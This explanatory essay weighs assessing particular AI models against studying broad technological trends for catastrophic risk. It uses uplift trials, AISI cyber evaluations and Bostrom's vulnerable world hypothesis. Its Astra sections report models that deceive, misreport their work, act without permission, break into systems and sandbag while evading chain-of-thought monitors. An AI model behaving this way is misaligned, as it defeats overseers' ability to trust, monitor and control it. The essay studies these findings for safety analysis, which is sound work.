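# Should catastrophic risk analysis focus on specific AI systems or on broad technological trends?

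## What a risk analyst has to choose

Catastrophic risk analysis is the study of how very large-scale harm could happen, how likely it is and what would prevent it. Engineers developed much of the method for nuclear reactors and aircraft, whose possible failures they could mostly list in advance. The method suits artificial intelligence (AI) poorly because the same model can tutor a student, write software or help someone plan a crime, and nobody can predict everything people will do with it. Anyone analyzing how AI might contribute to a catastrophe therefore has to choose what to study. Some analysts examine a single model before its developer releases it. Others study the companies that build the models, or technological change as a whole, of which AI is only one part.

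### The basic terms

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) uses "catastrophic risk" loosely to mean the risk of widespread harm on the scale of several million deaths, or of severe disruption to the world's social and political order. Existential risks are the catastrophic risks that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one if humanity recovered.

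Lawmakers set a far lower threshold. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced models, counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. So a company lawyer and a philosopher can both use the term "catastrophic risk" for events that differ in size by a factor of tens of thousands.

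A threat model describes how something an AI system can do could lead to harm, including who acts, what steps they take and what stands in their way. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, objects that the word "threat" implies an attacker, and some paths have none. In the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped wipe out almost $1 trillion of market value within half an hour, and the harm did not depend on anyone intending it. Chin prefers the term "risk pathway" and divides each pathway into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

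Developers look for hazards of this kind with capability evaluations, which test a model on tasks that matter to a threat model. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. A high test score is not yet a measure of risk. Jackson and colleagues call capabilities *sources* of risk, because a model that can explain how to grow a virus harms nobody until someone with bad intentions and a laboratory uses the explanation. Analysts also need to say whether they mean absolute risk, the total that a system poses, or marginal risk, the part it adds to what search engines, textbooks and rival models already make possible.

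The work goes on at three levels:

- System-level analysis takes one AI model, or one product built on it, as its object.
- Developer-level analysis takes a company and all the models it runs, including unreleased ones, and repeats the exercise at intervals.
- Trend-level analysis follows the course of a technology or a society over years, whichever model or company is ahead at the time.

An analyst who shifts between a developer's point of view and society's can lose track of what counts as a loss. The theft of proprietary information is itself a loss to the developer, while society has more reason to care about what the thieves do next. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) therefore keeps to the developer's point of view, and argues that merging the two would make the analysis "too diffuse to generate actionable requirements". As a result, it only notes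 connections to deaths or the loss of human control over critical infrastructure, because these are losses to society.

### Object, outcome and date

A risk analyst has to decide what to study, which outcome to worry about, and whether to attach a date. An analyst can be specific on one of these and general on the others, but people tend to describe the disagreement as a single choice between specific and general analysis.

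An analyst's choice of what to study determines what they can miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a long debate in AI policy over whether to regulate models or their uses, and propose regulating large companies instead. Their main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That September, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. An analyst who studied only models above the threshold would have missed it. A threshold based on a company's total research spending would have been a less precise indicator of danger, but a small, capable model would have been less likely to fall outside it.

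An analyst choosing which outcomes to study has to trade detail against coverage. An analyst who studies one specific catastrophe can follow the path to it step by step and find the step where a safeguard would do most good. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, took this narrow approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It asked whether AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

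A narrow analysis can miss much of the risk. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop where discussion among 22 experts suggested that many current methods in effect produce a lower bound on the danger, because nobody can model more than a fraction of the possible scenarios. A lower bound may be good enough for comparing two safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe. By contrast, the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, considers all threats to humanity's survival together. This includes every such threat by definition, but the total does not identify the step at which to intervene.

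A risk analyst has to choose what to date and over what period. METR's assessment covers 16 February to 16 March 2026, but it does not date a catastrophe. Forecasters estimate when a capability will arrive, ideally as a probability distribution over years, which people in the field call a timeline. Ord compares centuries. He argues that the risk is probably higher in this century than in the last, and that without serious efforts at protection it will keep rising with each century of technological progress.

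Capability thresholds usually apply when a model reaches them rather than on a set date. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for models that could significantly help, for example, expert-backed teams make and use chemical or biological weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.7 had not reached this threshold.

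The table shows how the choices combine in practice.

| Example | Object | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's judgement on Claude Opus 4.7, in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* | One model | One: chemical or biological weapons worse than COVID-19 | None |
| The bill SB 1047, as Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it | Every model above a computing threshold | A class: mass casualties or over $500 million in damage | None |
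| The risk report by METR | Four companies | One: a rogue deployment | One month of 2026 |
| The proposal by Ball and Ramakrishnan | The largest developers | A class: new risks from the most advanced AI | None |
| A remark on biotechnology by Chin | One field of technology | One: bioweapons that are easier and cheaper to develop | The next decade |
| The argument by Ord | Technology in general | A class: any existential catastrophe | Centuries |

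### One danger at two levels

Suppose a risk analyst is worried that AI will help someone make a pathogen that causes a pandemic. The analyst still has to choose whether to study specific AI systems or broad technological trends.

A system-level analyst estimates how much a given model helps a given user, and has to specify both because a model could help one group a lot and another hardly at all. Anthropic's lower threshold, for example, concerns people with undergraduate science or engineering degrees who pursue known weapons, while its higher one concerns better-equipped teams and novel weapons. The analyst also needs a baseline, an estimate of how the same people would do without the model. Uplift studies provide one. Researchers give some participants an AI system and others only the internet, then compare how they do on the same task. Because a realistic task might break national law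 or the Biological Weapons Convention, researchers substitute harmless ones such as growing low-risk bacteria. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), results were mixed by early 2026, with earlier studies finding little or no effect and a more recent one finding substantial help from models without safeguards.

Jackson and colleagues describe a way of turning such evidence into a number. In simplified form:

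expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds at every step × harm if it does

The analyst first estimates the total risk without the model, using historical data, and then estimates it with the model. For the second estimate, experts judge how much the model's test results should raise each factor. The marginal risk is the difference between the two totals.

A hypothetical example shows why the individual steps matter. Suppose an attack takes five steps and an unaided amateur has a 50 percent chance of completing each one. The chance of finishing is about 3 percent. Help that raises the chance at every step to 70 percent raises the chance of finishing to about 17 percent, more than five times as much. But if one step requires laboratory skill that a chatbot can't teach, and the chance of completing it stays at 1 percent, the same help on the other four steps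 leaves the chance of finishing at about 0.24 percent. Much of the argument over AI and biological weapons is about whether such a step exists. Some experts say that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures are still barriers for novices. Others respond that current models already provide some practical knowledge that people used to gain only by working in a lab.

Multiplying the probabilities also works only if success at one step doesn't change the odds at the next, and an AI model that is good at one step is probably good at the neighbouring ones. Modelling these dependencies takes a lot of work, because five quantities form ten pairs and ten form forty-five. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence and that this assumption is rarely justified.

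Analyzing one model produces an estimate, usually a rough one, of how much risk it adds. That estimate can help a developer decide whether to release the model, hold it back or add safeguards. The threshold it is compared with can also be vague. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that Anthropic finds it hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower of its two biological thresholds.

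A trend-level analyst instead asks how fast the cost and skill needed to make the same pathogen are falling. Chin uses the example of the 2001 anthrax attack in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the attacker had sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to grow, dry and store highly purified spores. A trend-level analyst would ask how many people could have done this in 2001, how many could do it now and how many will be able to in ten years.

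A risk analyst needs measurements that are repeated over time, and most of these are not about any one model. Examples include the price of made-to-order DNA and the share of laboratory work that machines can take over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* plots the best score any AI system had reached at each date on tests related to weapons work, as a percentage of experts' scores. The leading systems now approach or exceed the experts on a range of these tests. The report also tracks the growing number of AI tools for designing biological molecules. One survey of 375 such tools found that only 3 percent had any safeguards. General-purpose agents can now operate some of these tools and laboratory equipment, so a user who could never have run the specialist software can ask for a result in ordinary language.

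Together, these series give a range of estimates for how the number of people capable of an attack grows over the years. The estimates are little help to a company deciding whether to release a model next week, but they can inform slower, more public decisions, such as whether to make suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA, how much to spend on disease surveillance and broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, and whether to clean the air in buildings. Antivirals and clean air protect people from a pathogen regardless of which AI model, if any, helped make it.

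The two analyses can disagree even if neither contains a mistake. Evaluators generally test one tool at a time, but an attacker might plan with one model, design with a second and order materials through a third service, and each could look harmless alone. Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a growing risk. If each of ten successive models raises an attacker's chances by a tenth over the one before, no single release stands out, but the chances end up about 2.6 times as high. The system-level analyst can guard against this by always comparing with a person who has no AI, but Jackson and colleagues expect that comparison to get harder, because reliable data on unaided attacks will become scarce as AI spreads into ordinary work.

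### The dispute in two statements

One forum contributor argues that attention should go to the accelerating growth of knowledge, because it produces all the threats. In this view, dangers will arrive faster and faster, human ability to deal with them is limited, and solving AI would not help people who then die in a nuclear war. The contributor does not object to work on particular dangers, only to a strategy that consists of nothing else.

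The other statement comes from a commenter on *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, a post whose writer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 to 20 percent. In the discussion, the post's writer had defended technology as, on average, a civilising force. The commenter replied that averages are a poor guide to rare extremes, and that dangerous AI is itself a "tail risk" of technology, meaning a rare and extreme outcome. The commenter recommends tracing the tail risk of something so broad to narrower causes, so that effort goes to advanced AI or nuclear weapons and not to speedboats. This requires identifying the causes in time, which the writer of the first statement doubts is possible.

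## The case for assessing particular AI systems

Before releasing an advanced AI model, a developer can test whether it could do something catastrophic and then decide how to respond. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) was an early proposal for how to do this. The paper had 21 authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and various universities and institutes, and the large developers now do much of what it proposed.

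They called for capability evaluations and for alignment evaluations, which examine what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for harm, such as whether it resists a shutdown. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned (pursuing aims its developer didn't intend). This assumption is pessimistic but useful, because a developer can act on a test of ability without first working out who would misuse the model, or why.

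### From a threat model to a system card

Assessing a particular system starts with a threat model, such as a person, or the model acting by itself, breaking into a company's network and taking control of it. The attack requires finding software flaws, writing code that exploits them, moving from machine to machine and avoiding detection, so evaluators test the model for these abilities. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine categories of dangerous abilities, including deception, weapons acquisition and self-replication. They left out structural risks, which depend on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, because tests of a model reveal less about them.

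Someone then has to build tasks that stand in for the threat. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes such tasks from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. AISI used them to test Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Some are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025. Because each challenge tests a few skills in isolation, while a real attack strings dozens of steps together, AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps, from the first reconnaissance to a full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

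Evaluators must draw out a model's best performance, or they will underestimate what it can do. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step made it much better at some tasks. AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

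Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of its 10 attempts. With so few attempts, that result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Average progress is steadier evidence. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it has access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

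A developer next compares the evidence with a capability threshold. OpenAI's thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them.
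- Given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from beginning to end.

The Last Ones could not show that a model meets either condition, because the network isn't well protected. No test score corresponds to "many" systems or "well-protected" ones, so experts have to judge whether the evidence is enough.

If a model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, restricts access or withholds the model. It then publishes a system card, which describes the tests, results and safeguards. Shevlane and colleagues proposed that these decisions start well before release. Developers would test weaker models to forecast what a planned one will be able to do, keep testing during training, and delay or pause training if the results are worrying enough. After release, they would keep monitoring the model and could withdraw it at any time.

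### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI went through most of this procedure in public in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that it had. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that designation.

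Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for flaws that are already public. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI rebuilt the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a web page that broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer, and it combined several flaws in the operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

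OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, including pausing some training for two weeks after OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then decided to release Astra with restrictions. It trained the model to refuse more requests for help with attacks, added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In tests with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's training, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would not be enough at that rate. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 59 percent chance of getting at least one answer, so the monitoring and access limits also matter. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports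 that the company warned the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

Broad release under the name GPT-6 Astra began on 3 September. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September OpenAI confirmed it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned an October launch. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* attributes the decision to alignment tests, in which GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and at times failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

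The same model was better at completing complex tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it showed less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it is hard to make an agent push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. A developer that measured only task completion would have seen progress.

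### Why one model is a good place to start

These decisions show an advantage of assessing a particular model: people can experiment on it. Several teams can give the same model the same task, change one condition, run it again and debate the measured difference. Analysts can measure a trend too, but they can't rerun it under other conditions.

A particular AI system also has somebody who can be held responsible for it. OpenAI trained Astra, decides who may use it and can change it. The European Union's AI Act builds on this by giving companies duties for each general-purpose model they provide that poses "systemic risk". According to Jackson and colleagues, the Code of Practice that goes with the Act calls on these companies to estimate and model the risks with "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them.

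A company developing a particular system also has to decide at some point whether to release it. Before release, it can withhold the model without taking anything away from anyone. Afterwards, customers have built products on it, and if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it can't recall the copies. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the tests came before the October launch.

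Testing the model also catches dangers that a review of its uses would miss. Many rules sort uses by risk, so a medical or policing application gets more scrutiny than a homework helper. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities could pose a risk even in a setting that looks harmless. Classifying a homework helper as low-risk, for example, offers no protection if its model can also write exploits.

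The weakness of this approach is that the developer assesses its own system. OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, ran the tests, and judged its own safeguards sufficient for release. Independent tests can produce different results. OpenAI put models in a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, with very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI, in its own simulations, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software or suppliers they trust.

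Both results can be correct, because the tests gave the models different temptations in different settings. But anyone who had seen only OpenAI's simulation would have reached the opposite conclusion about which model stays within its limits. This disagreement supports Shevlane and colleagues' argument for outside audits as well as internal tests. It also suggests that how well a model stays within its limits is not a single quantity that one test can measure.

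### Is safety a property of the model?

A more basic objection is that even honest tests of a model can't establish that it is safe. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer questions about a model's safety without specifying who is using it, where, and for what.

Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker's email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. A model can write a convincing phishing email for a particular person from public information. But the email might only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to look at a document. The harm is in the attachment, which the attacker never shows to the model. A model that refused to write any such email would also have to refuse ordinary ones, including legitimate marketing. The problem is that the model lacks the information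 it would need to tell a good request from a bad one, not that its safety training is too weak, and a cleverer model would lack that information too.

The two writers see the same pattern in bioterrorism and disinformation. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about synthetic biology in general, so ensuring that a model never helped one would mean having it refuse all bioengineering requests. Someone who spreads disinformation can ask a model for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

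They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which also protect people from emails written by humans. They would keep red teaming, in which testers attack a model or use it to attack something else, but would change its purpose. In their view, testers should find out what attackers can newly do, early enough for defenders to prepare, instead of asking whether people can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes. They also think testers should work for someone other than the developer, which has little reason to build the most powerful attack it can and then admit that its own product makes the attack possible.

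AISI's test of Mythos Preview fits this description quite well. AISI estimated what an attacker could do with the model, without declaring it safe or unsafe, and advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep good logs.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual abuse material involving children is harmful however it is used, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce it. Another exception is copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that the model lacks the information to determine whether the subject consented. They still accept that refusing to generate any nude images is a reasonable tradeoff for a developer to make, unlike refusing to write any emails.

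Given that concession, the dispute is about how many honest users lose something when a model refuses, rather than about principle. On this reasoning, restrictions on a model make little sense for phishing, because nearly everyone writes emails. They make a good deal of sense for Astra's most advanced cyber functions, because very few people need a working exploit for an unknown browser flaw, and a company can check who those people are.

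Cullen O'Keefe (2024) made a similar reply in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He agreed with many of the essay's points but argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the level of the model, and sometimes at the level of the product or the setting in which people use it. In his view, choosing well takes skill, and blanket statements that rule out either are unhelpful. His argument doesn't show that a developer can certify a model as safe, nor did he intend it to.

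The disagreement also depends on the threat model. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and other cases where a model goes wrong by itself. The phishing example works because the attacker hides something from the model, but a model can act without the user's permission, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, without anyone hiding anything from it. Whether that leads to harm still depends on what the agent can access, but the tendency belongs to the model, tests of the model revealed it, and OpenAI can try to remove it with further training. O'Keefe did not limit his point to misuse, so it covers such cases.

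Astra's ability to find unknown flaws lies between these cases, since an attacker and a defender may ask for the same thing. OpenAI addressed this partly by training the model to refuse and partly through safeguards outside the model. OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and its monitoring of those users takes in more context than a single exchange. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended something similar, arguing that an account with hundreds of queries is easier to judge than each query alone.

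Engineers in older industries have already met the problem of assessing a component separately from its use. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call work on the model "upstream" and work on the finished product in its setting "downstream". A humanoid robot in a care home has to limit the force it uses on frail people, while in a factory its most important protection may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they start work. Some safety standards do let engineers analyse a component separately, but McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult. One of them advised on an electric car motor that could be fitted one per wheel, one per axle or in other combinations, and analysing all of these was more complex than analysing an actual design. A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than the motor.

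Jackson and colleagues prefer to model the risk of a whole AI system, including its tools and interfaces, rather than the model alone. Shevlane and colleagues had earlier recommended testing models both with and without such additions. Most practical work on particular systems now falls between these two positions, and the current debate is about how much of the setting a test has to include.

### When a model can recognise a test

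Unlike a bridge or a drug, an AI model may be able to distinguish an alignment test from ordinary use. For example, the company in the task may have an invented name, or the opportunity to misbehave may be suspiciously convenient. If the model acts differently when it detects such signs, the test doesn't measure what it will do after release.

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can detect the test and behave well during it. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, that a test exposes the tendency nine times out of ten, and that harmless models always pass. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If a dangerous model detects the test half the time and behaves well whenever it does, a pass lowers the chance only to almost 6 percent. If it always detects the test, the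 chance stays at 10 percent.

A model that recognizes a test of ability could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and so stay below a capability threshold. A success, such as finishing all 32 steps of The Last Ones, is still evidence of ability, because a model can't do better than it is able to. Recognition therefore weakens reassuring results most. It can also make alarming results harder to interpret, because a model that treats a simulation as a game might do things in it that it would not do to a real company.

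OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, provides direct evidence on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in evaluations. OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag while avoiding detection by monitors that read its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Astra was able to do this. It was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and less likely to include anything incriminating there. This is evidence that Astra can evade the monitors, but OpenAI had told it to do so, and alignment tests found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. However, those tests measure behaviour, and Astra's ability to evade monitors is a reason to put less weight on them.

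Evaluators can respond by making tests more like real work. In a simulation OpenAI ran on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra set off roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators can also vary the settings widely, keep some tests secret so that developers can't train on them, and train a copy of the model further to bring out abilities it isn't showing. They can study the model's internal computations for signs that its reports differ from what it represents internally. After release, they can watch what it does when the stakes are real.

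None of these is a complete answer. Shevlane and colleagues warned that developers who keep rejecting models that fail the tests may gradually select training methods that produce models that are good at passing those tests, including deceptive models. OpenAI concluded from the Astra results that the field needs ways to audit alignment that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

### How quickly the findings expire

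Even an accurate assessment describes only one version of one model, and versions change fast. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ranks models on an index that combines many tests of ability. From February 2024 to June 2026, the top-ranked model changed 17 times, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks.

Careful experiments with people take a long time. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised uplift trial in which 153 novices did laboratory work in biology. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet. If the two groups were about equal in size, that is roughly four people against five, so the trial couldn't have detected a small effect on finishing the whole sequence. The models dated from the middle of 2025, and with a new leading model every seven weeks,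 the lead could have changed four or five times before the results were published. The trial is good evidence that the models it tested did not turn novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence about the models available when it was published.

Findings about a model can go out of date even if no new model is released. After its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI received a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the new checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier one. Chance could account for some of that difference, but it is less likely to explain the result on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had completed before and that the new checkpoint finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

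The product around a model can change too. OpenAI (2026) has revised the GPT-6 Astra system card since its release. On 22 September it noted updates to some of the alignment evaluations, and a week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A user who leaves a dot running all day is using the same model in a new setting.

Evaluators also have to build harder tests as models improve, because a test that every new model passes can't show which is more dangerous. In May 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks in AISI's set of narrower cyber tests, even though each attempt was limited to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI could no longer calculate how long a task the best models can handle. AISI is now developing simulated networks with active defences.

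Findings that a model lacks a dangerous ability go out of date faster than findings that it has one. A 2025 test showing that the best models could not do something is weak evidence about the models of 2026, while a dangerous ability in one model is usually a sign that others will soon have it. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's first report could help Anthropic decide what to do with Mythos Preview, but Anthropic did not control the release of GPT-5.5.

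## The case for starting from technology as a whole

Some analysts start with a dangerous ability instead of the model that has it, because a developer can't control what its rivals release. They ask what technology will allow people to do, how many people will be able to do it, and whether society could survive the result. They see an AI model as one of several ways people might gain a dangerous ability.

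### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

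Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if some glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could have begged his colleagues not to publish, but to persuade them he would have had to explain the danger, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but the people it shut out would have tried to guess why. Once the secret was out, no government could have removed all the glass and metal in the country. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people acting out of curiosity would have destroyed many cities.

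The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". By this Bostrom means a world with three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
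- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is about 1.2 billion people today, which is far more than the several million deaths that usually count as a catastrophe, but short of extinction. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

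### Four kinds of vulnerability

Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would be an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes too easy. The threshold for "too easy" depends on how much damage one success would do. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions, one success anywhere would be enough to devastate civilization. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which at today's population would be over 8,000 people.

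The other kinds of vulnerability don't require anyone with unusual motives. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have an incentive to cause devastation. During the Cold War, submarines made a nuclear first strike unattractive because the attacker couldn't find and destroy them all. If an invention had made submarines easy to track, each side would have had a reason to strike first.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up. Bostrom's example is a planet on which greenhouse gases cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three. This type of vulnerability is close to accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover.

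A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden danger that causes devastation by accident. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The Manhattan Project's physicists had earlier calculated, correctly, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

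Tests of one AI model for dangerous knowledge are mostly relevant to Type-1 vulnerabilities. The two Type-2 kinds resemble the structural risks that Shevlane and colleagues left out of their proposal. Finding Type-2 vulnerabilities requires studying incentives across a whole society.

### What stability would cost

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world stable: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing well enough to stop almost any attempt at destruction, and establishing global governance strong enough to bind states. He expects little from restricting technology across the board, because stopping all invention is unrealistic and he would count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe itself.

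Changing motives also reduces risk less than one might expect. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many willing people a new weapon would require to cause disaster. Suppose a thousand people are willing, and the number required is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, or 100 and 1,000. Cutting the number of willing people to 500 then averts disaster only if the weapon requires more than 500, and the probability of that is about 10 percent. If the range covers six factors of ten instead of three, the probability is about 5 percent.

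That leaves policing and governance. To show what sufficiently strong policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software flags suspicious activity to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

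The political harm could be much greater. Despots could use such a system to prevent rebellion, and people who knew that everything was recorded might stop saying anything unconventional. If a world government adopted a bad ideology, there might be no rival society left to show that a better way exists. Building the system but leaving it switched off, which Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism", is also dangerous because whoever gains power later could switch it on.

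But waiting until a black ball appears might not work either, because the system would take years to build and, in a bad case, there could be only hours or days of warning. Bostrom doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and he deliberately leaves most of the arguments against surveillance and world government to others.

His more immediate suggestions are much milder. They include background checks for staff in certain laboratories, better monitoring of disease outbreaks, and having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

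### Nielsen's argument about superhuman AI

AI has only a small part in Bostrom's paper. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, makes it central. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute who once wrote a book on neural networks, considers artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks and can act in the physical world. His argument runs roughly as follows:

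1. Deep understanding of nature is dual use, meaning that it gives people power to do both good and harm.
2. Nature may contain "recipes for ruin", which are cheap, simple technologies that could end humanity or kill most people.
3. ASI would find such recipes much sooner and reduce the skill needed to carry them out.
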